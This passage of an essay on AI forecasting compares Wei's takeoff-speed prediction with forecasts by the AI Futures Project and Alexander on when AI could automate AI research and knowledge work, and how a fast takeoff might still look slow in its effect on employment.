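Wei's forecast is the only one in the table about how long something will take. The others are about when AI will reach some level, and a late arrival could still be followed by a fast takeoff. If AI learned to do all AI research in 2032 and r was well above 1, progress would look gradual until 2032 and abrupt in the months after. An early arrival could also lead to a slow takeoff, if r was low or experiments kept holding up research.

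The AI Futures Project comes closest to directly contradicting Wei. If AI replaced human researchers in mid-2027 and could automate all white-collar work before 2028, the second step would follow the first within about six months. Alexander's median date for AI that can do most knowledge work falls within a decade of Wei's post, but he gives only a 50% chance that AI will be doing even half of those jobs within ten years of becoming able to do 90% of them. A takeoff could therefore look slow if judged by its effect on employment, even if the AI itself had improved very quickly.
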